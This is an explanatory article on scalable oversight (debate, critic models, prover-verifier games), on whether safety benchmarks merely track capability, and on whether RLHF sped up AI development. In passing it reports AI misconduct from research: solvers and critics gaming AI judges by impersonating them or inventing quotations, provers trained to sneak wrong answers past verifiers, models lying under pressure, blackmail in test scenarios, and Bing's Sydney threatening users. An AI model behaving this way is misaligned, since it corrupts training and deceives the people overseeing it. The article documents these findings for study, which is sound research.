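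*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a similar result with language models, using debaters that could read a text the judge could not. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimized to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters against themselves. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of its researchers said debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

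Debate could easily help in these experiments because the debaters could quote passages that the judge had never seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate always beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

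Consultancy is also a weak baseline if it forces a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by having a strong model argue for its own solution to a coding or logic problem, with or without a critic that was free to agree. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

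| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving them reinforces faulty reasoning. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals and used less compute. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

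### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on human judges, using scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. They had about half the judges start with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy did not help. Debate corrected many mistaken judges, but 57.6% is still not far above guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

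AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was just short of statistically significant. Both models had scored far higher than the human judges before reading the debates, so they had less to learn from the debaters.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, debate raised human accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges imitating particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than a person even if debate improves the person more, so a developer choosing a judge would need to know both how accurate each one is and how much debate improves it.

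### A model that finds faults

OpenAI designed CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it with RLHF to write critiques of code. To get code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe them. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code.

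CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT instead.

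The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When people rechecked answers the critic had flagged, they substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second rater without a critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported both nonexistent and trivial bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

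McAleese and colleagues stated that scalable oversight aims to improve the judge's assessments, not the capability of the model being judged. They expected better ratings to produce a better model, but did not test this because training one model with assisted ratings and another without would have been too expensive. They also warned that critics could introduce new, consistent errors into the ratings, which the model would then learn to exploit in training.

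Other researchers use critique directly to improve performance. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers, and the strong model tries again. The method keeps a comment for training only if the new answer is correct and the comment passes a separate check for relevance. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains a critic to tell good answers from bad, then to give feedback that helps another model improve its answers. Both papers present their methods as scalable oversight, although the methods largely reward the correctness of the revised answer.

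### Training a model through debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines a question that McAleese and colleagues left untested, whether a better judge leads to a better model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

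The same model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct, and the rewards, before any penalties for format or length, were

**solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r**

where r is the share of votes for the solver. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, this behavior did not appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

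Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate performed slightly better than training on an AI judge alone, but it needed more training steps and used half of each batch to train the critic, so the two methods were not compared at equal compute. Where correct answers are available, training on them is simpler and works better. Kenton and colleagues accept this and intend debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where nobody has an answer key, but they have not yet shown that it works there.

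The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques grew until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and nitpicked the wording of problems. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's answer. A rebuttal from the solver helped in that setting, whereas Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in tests of finished models.

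Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because its role is to get the solver's mistakes penalized during training. Developers would then discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They expect the main safety benefit to come from not rewarding a model for cheating, since a model that is often rewarded for cheating might learn to cheat more generally. The experiment found less cheating on mathematics but did not test whether the model was less deceptive elsewhere. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, though they describe this as a relatively mild test.

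### The cost of checkable answers

A model can also learn to make its own work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family solely to get school-level math problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

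The researchers then trained the large model, called the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing in pretraining. In a "helpful" role the prover tried to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a "sneaky" role it tried to write wrong ones that the verifier accepted. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the same problem and role. The prover's reward was

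**R = s × v if v > 0, and R = −1 otherwise**

Here s is +1 if the solution matches the prover's role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and −1 otherwise. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest tricks, so the prover had to find different ones.

The ideal result has two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate these properties, but the training did transfer to people, who became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. The method failed both when the verifier was far too small and when it was as large as the prover.

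Training a model to produce checkable solutions made it substantially less accurate than training it only to be correct, a gap OpenAI calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's checkable model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. OpenAI wrote that its method achieved half of the gain from correctness-only training, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40% and a gain of about 20 points.

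Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by splitting the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", rewrites its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers.

| Model | OpenAI's experiment | Kim and Lee's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | 57.0% |
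| Trained for correct and checkable answers | 60% | 22.3% |
| Correct answers, then a translator | Not tested | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss, though running a second model takes more computing. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that their version of the ordinary method may have done badly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Both experiments used older models on school mathematics, so they show that the tax can be large but not how large it would be in a current model.

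Using a translator would also avoid training the solver's chain of thought to look clear. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions. But a clear proof written afterwards only helps people check the answer, and may not show how the solver reached it.

### Use in deployed models

CriticGPT came closest to being used to train a deployed product. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was "beginning the work" of giving similar critics to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming too subtle for raters to spot. It did not name a released model trained with the critics' help. Fixing subtle mistakes makes a product both better and safer, so even confirmed use would not show whether OpenAI mainly wanted a better product or a safer one.

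The evidence for the other two methods comes from research models. OpenAI's provers had no extensive post-training and worked on a single set of problems. DeepMind says it plans to continue its research on debate training, and expects AI judges to supply more of the reward in future training.

Debate was originally proposed to help people judge work beyond their own ability. Released models have used related methods, but mainly for other purposes. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used self-critique for safety, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used a verifier to get better proofs.

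## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability

To show that RLHF, debate or any other method has a negative alignment tax, researchers need a measure of safety that does not rise just because a model is more capable. Scores on many popular safety benchmarks do rise with capability, so a company could train a larger model, do nothing new about safety, and still report better results for truthfulness or ethics.

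In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to find safety benchmarks that measure general capability. They wanted benchmarks to reward differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other abilities. Safetywashing, as they defined it, is presenting work as safety research when it makes no such progress. They contrasted AI with computer engineering, where it is usually easy to tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as capability and safety are in AI, a company could market a faster computer as a more secure one.

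### How the test works

The method begins with the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. This gives each model a single number:

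**capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_b z_b**

Here z₁ to z_b are the model's standardized scores on b benchmarks, and the w's are the weights. Finally, the researchers rank the models by capability score and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

In this formula, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

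The table applies the method to four invented models. With only two capability tests, both get the same weight, 0.71.

| Model | Math | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.7 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.7 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.3 | 45 | 75 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 2.1 | 70 | 55 |

The truthfulness quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 10, so the correlation is 0. A developer who replaced model A with model D could advertise a large gain in truthfulness without having worked on it, but could not do the same with jailbreak resistance.

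### Results for 53 models

Ren and colleagues ran the test separately on 27 base models and 26 chat models, all with open weights, using 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The capability score accounted for 78.3% of the variation in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models.

They reported correlations as percentages (80% means 0.8) and treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The table gives some results for chat models, scored so that a higher number always means safer.

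| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
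| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from the public | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

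The team found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for claims about RLHF because they measure whether people, or a model judging in their place, like an assistant's answers. People like competent answers, so a higher score on either benchmark is good evidence that the assistant is more useful but weak evidence that it is safer.

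A strongly negative correlation also means that a benchmark tracks capability. WMDP scores a knowledge test in reverse, so a model's safety score falls as it learns more biology. Nobody can use such a benchmark for safetywashing, since a larger model will do worse on it. WMDP can show whether a safety technique removes dangerous knowledge that scaling would otherwise add.

Small differences in how researchers measure a property can reverse its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, pairs passages with two kinds of questions: those the passage answers and ambiguous ones it does not. Performance on the answerable questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions only for contrast, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

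Calibration is a clearer case because the mathematics explains the difference. Suppose a model is right with probability p and always reports confidence c. Its average squared error, which is the idea behind a common measure called the Brier score, is

**(p − c)² + p(1 − p)**

If a model reports the same confidence on every question, its Brier score is the sum of its calibration error and a term that depends only on how often it is right. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. One that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence is badly calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.0575, since lower is better. On MMLU, a good Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

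### What a correlation across models cannot show

The test evaluates benchmarks and does not show whether a particular safety technique worked. Suppose a training method adds ten points to every invented model's score on the truthfulness quiz and leaves math and knowledge unchanged. The ranks stay the same, so the correlation is still 0.8, even though the method made the models more truthful. InstructGPT scored better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 models of the same size, so the benchmark's high correlation is a reason for caution about that result but does not refute it.

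The same problem affects the team's criticism of scalable oversight. They noted that its researchers use GPQA and QuALITY, found that both benchmarks measure capability, and concluded that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving capability. The criticism fits methods that mainly reward a model for correcting its own answers, but it fits debate experiments less well because they measure the judge's accuracy, not the debaters'.

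In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), part of the team argued from the results that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable. They reasoned that developers will keep making models more capable, so problems that shrink with capability will become less important without special effort. The title refers to an older observation that methods able to exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods that improve results with a fixed amount.

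A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far and are weak evidence about the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their makers may have done more safety work on them. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received more safety training.

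adamk, one of the researchers, largely agreed. He replied that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks researchers choose, and that they may not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical starting point for judging which problems will persist, and thought the method made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

The team's own data support the objection. On HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and safety scores was −79.2% for base models but only −31.4% for chat models, which had gone through post-training. Base models have no refusal training, so a more capable one can give more harmful help. The effect of model size on TruthfulQA has also changed over time, as larger models repeated more misconceptions early on, but later and still larger ones repeated fewer.

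A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can even be a sign of success. If someone found a method that made models both safer and more capable, and the makers of the best models adopted it first, safety would rise with capability across the industry. The benchmark would then look suitable for safetywashing because the method had worked. adamk and colleagues say the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, which is close to what advocates of negative alignment taxes want.

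Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the paper paired correlation with the slope of the line relating capability to safety scores. A benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot as models improve. If all models score between 50 and 52, the more capable ones may consistently score slightly higher, but a two-point gain is too small to advertise. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters, and added that a targeted safety method would usually stand out on a benchmark with such a narrow spread.

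A safety property that improves with capability may still need work, because people use today's models before better ones replace them, and a model can improve on a benchmark without becoming reliable enough for its new uses. adamk and colleagues also acknowledge that a benchmark closely correlated with capability may not measure the property it was meant to. TruthfulQA's correlation is therefore good evidence that it is a poor test of honesty, but not that models will become honest as they become more capable.

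More capable models also need to be safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that evaluators might reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that models can become more truthful while posing more risk overall.

### Repetitions on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the test on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After excluding eight for technical reasons, they asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks for different things rank them differently.

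Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, meaning more capable models tended to do worse. The results held for models released both before and after October 2024.

The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, does not distinguish bias from poor reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

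Refusal tests did measure something distinct. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can improve either score by giving up some of the other. Desai and colleagues also found that scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than subject did, at least for refusal, reasoning and comprehension. Two tests may therefore agree because both use an AI grader. The researchers caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks does not prove bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

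*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records the model labels correctly, had a correlation of only 0.16.

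A more basic flaw in F1 is that a program can outscore some models without assessing the records. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labeled everything unsafe would be right 52.7% of the time and would catch every unsafe record. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a small sample can mislead. Across their first seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

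The link between capability and misconduct was similarly unstable. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation weakened to −0.16 after the researchers added 19 models, though that change could be due to chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety despite similar capability scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter, but each developer contributed only a few models.

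Statistical adjustment can show whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each safety ranking that knowledge scores predicted, then correlated what was left. AgentHarm results and resistance to jailbreaks still correlated at 0.72 among 19 models, with a wide uncertainty range (0.17 to 0.97). The two should agree, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The result shows that this tendency doesn't only reflect general knowledge, but it doesn't show that either test measures safety as a whole.

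### Separating capability from conduct

A weak model can also look safe on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this score was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on GPQA. It may have refused often or been unable to finish the tasks.

*PropensityBench* (2025) avoids this problem by making misconduct easy. An agent gets a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that the instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put growing pressure on the agent to finish. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak agent can use it. The benchmark measures how often agents use the forbidden tool across 5,874 scenarios involving biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources.

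*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing what a model believes with what it says under pressure. In each of its 1,500 examples, the model answers neutral questions about a fact several times, and consistent answers establish its belief. The model also gets a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. A mistaken belief counts against the model's accuracy but not its honesty.

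Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a correlation of 87.3%) and lower on honesty (−59.9%). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The correlations are strong evidence that scaling alone did not make models of that period honest, and that a test of factual accuracy would have wrongly suggested it did.

The negative correlation may exaggerate how much less honest larger models are. MASK does not count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, and weaker models probably know fewer of the facts. They may therefore seem more honest partly because they know less, just as a weak agent may behave well partly because it lacks the skill to misbehave. Comparing lying rates only on facts that every model knew would reduce this problem.

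### What a sound test would report

The clearest test of a negative alignment tax would train two copies of one model with the same amount of compute, one with the safety method and one without, then measure capability and safety separately. This would deal with shash42's objection, because the two copies would not differ in age, size or developer.

Ren and colleagues doubt that it is enough for researchers to adopt a convention of holding the model constant. In image recognition research, early measures of robustness controlled for general ability, but later work gradually returned to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues think that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise the score in whatever way is easiest. This is a good reason to design benchmarks whose scores cannot rise through capability gains alone, but it does not weaken an individual experiment that properly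 holds the model constant.

When a safety method also makes a model more capable, even a controlled pair of models can't show whether the safety score rose only because capability did. A third model that reaches the same capability through ordinary training can help to answer this. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 50 |
| Same computing, with the safety method | 66 | 62 |
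| More ordinary training, until equally capable | 66 | 60 |

The method has a negative alignment tax, because capability is 6 points higher than the first model's with the same compute. Safety rose by 12 points, but ordinary training that produced the same capability raised it by 10, so only 2 points are differential safety progress. Calling the method a safety breakthrough would be safetywashing, though a company would still be right to use it because it improves the model efficiently.

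The safety measures should include at least one that does not improve with capability alone, such as a test of lying under pressure. Any test of harmful answers should be paired with a test of wrongful refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting capability and safe behavior separately rather than as one combined score. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Repeating the training several times would show whether a two-point gain is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

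OpenAI trained models with rewards for good conduct, which came close to this design, but the reported gains did not extend to mathematics or coding.

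## Did useful safety research speed up AI development?

A safety method that makes models more useful may also speed up the development of the systems it was meant to make safe. Researchers have debated this mostly in the case of RLHF, because people worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In January 2023, Paul Christiano published a defense of his part in that work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed it in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates of the work's effect in dollars and weeks.

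### Christiano's defense

When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he already expected simple human feedback to fail on work that people cannot judge, and he was interested in more ambitious methods of oversight. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF to answer that objection. Debate and similar methods build directly on RLHF because they also need a reward learned from an expensive overseer. Christiano added that few people will listen to a warning about an advanced failure of RLHF if nobody has built the basic version.

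He gave two main reasons to think the work had done little to speed up AI. First, safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to accelerate it, so their incidental contribution to capabilities should be small too. Second, he thought RLHF in particular mattered little to companies' revenue, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable.

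Christiano's second reason was that delaying progress now makes it faster later. If developers avoid RLHF, he argued, people underestimate what existing models can do and invest less, then investment jumps when they discover their mistake. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since a field that already spends heavily has less room to speed up suddenly. He also expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he values an extra year then more than an extra year now.

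In a later discussion, Christiano used rough numbers to illustrate the tradeoff in speeding up AI. If a discovery makes AI look a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because computing power, the training of new researchers and other slow processes don't speed up as much. The world would then lose a year of the early period and gain half a year of the late one. If late years are twice as valuable, the two effects cancel. Even so, he thought that accelerating AI had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, though he considered it fairly likely that he would change his mind.

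Christiano added a footnote after readers interpreted the post in very different ways. In it, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

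One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, so the work was neutral at best. Christiano replied that the main effect anyone has in science is to make things happen sooner, and that the benefits of an earlier start have to be weighed against the harms. He conceded that the benefits had been smaller than he hoped. Debate and related methods turned out to need models about 100 times as large as he had expected, so safety researchers could have worked on something else first and left RLHF for later.

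### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka thought Christiano had badly underestimated RLHF's commercial importance. He said RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He estimated that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

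He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half years) without any laboratory focused on capabilities building its own RLHF system. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had done the original work at OpenAI.

Christiano answered that RLHF had made a real but modest difference to OpenAI's models. He thought three other things mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the user, whereas its earlier models were meant for software developers. It had also made ChatGPT easy for anyone to try. Finally, the public was very surprised because it had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was, or how much language models had improved since. He expected that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations.

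Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion figure than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside companies such as Google, and he estimated the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Once Christiano understood this, he was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about how much time the money would save.

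| Estimate by | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards very advanced AI than most AI spending does, and so should count for three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the competition between companies. Besides the lost time, he worried most that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and would make regulation harder.

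All these numbers are guesses, and only Christiano's first one is about RLHF research itself. Estimating RLHF's effect from the others requires multiplying them by the share of ChatGPT's effect that RLHF caused. This gives at least four to eight weeks using Habryka's figures, but very little using Christiano's, because he thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF. Their disagreement about RLHF's share therefore matters more than their disagreement about ChatGPT's overall effect.

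### What would have happened without RLHF

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Christiano's explanation in an interview that same month. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, developers had access to the model for ChatGPT for about ten months before ChatGPT came out. Altman believed that people wanted to use such models through dialogue, and he kept urging developers to build products that worked that way. They didn't quite do it, so OpenAI did. He was puzzled that the result surprised anyone.

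This is good evidence that the interface was necessary, but weaker evidence that it was enough. One reader of the transcript assumed that Altman meant text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, and pointed out that outside developers couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's newer models on conversations. Another recalled that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Developers may therefore have failed to build ChatGPT because they lacked the technical means or OpenAI's permission.

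A closer comparison is between two of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that showed modest differences. Because human feedback shaped both models, the comparison can show what reinforcement learning added, but not what a chatbot with no human feedback would have been like. The newer model may also have had better data.

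An average score may also not reflect what mattered commercially. Habryka argued that RLHF gives developers finer control over a chatbot, including whether it says the kind of offensive things that had ruined earlier chatbots. Another commenter suggested that RLHF is only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. If so, RLHF could have made ChatGPT possible as a mass product while barely changing its performance on ordinary tasks.

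Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened and insulted users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that imitation alone did not produce a commercially viable product. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Because of these differences, and because Sydney's training method is only a guess, the case supports Habryka's view only slightly.

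The evidence is no better on whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano noted that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. He wanted an example of an RLHF team that Christiano's circle had not influenced. Every leading laboratory later adopted the method, but only after seeing it work, so their adoption is little evidence of when they would have found it themselves.

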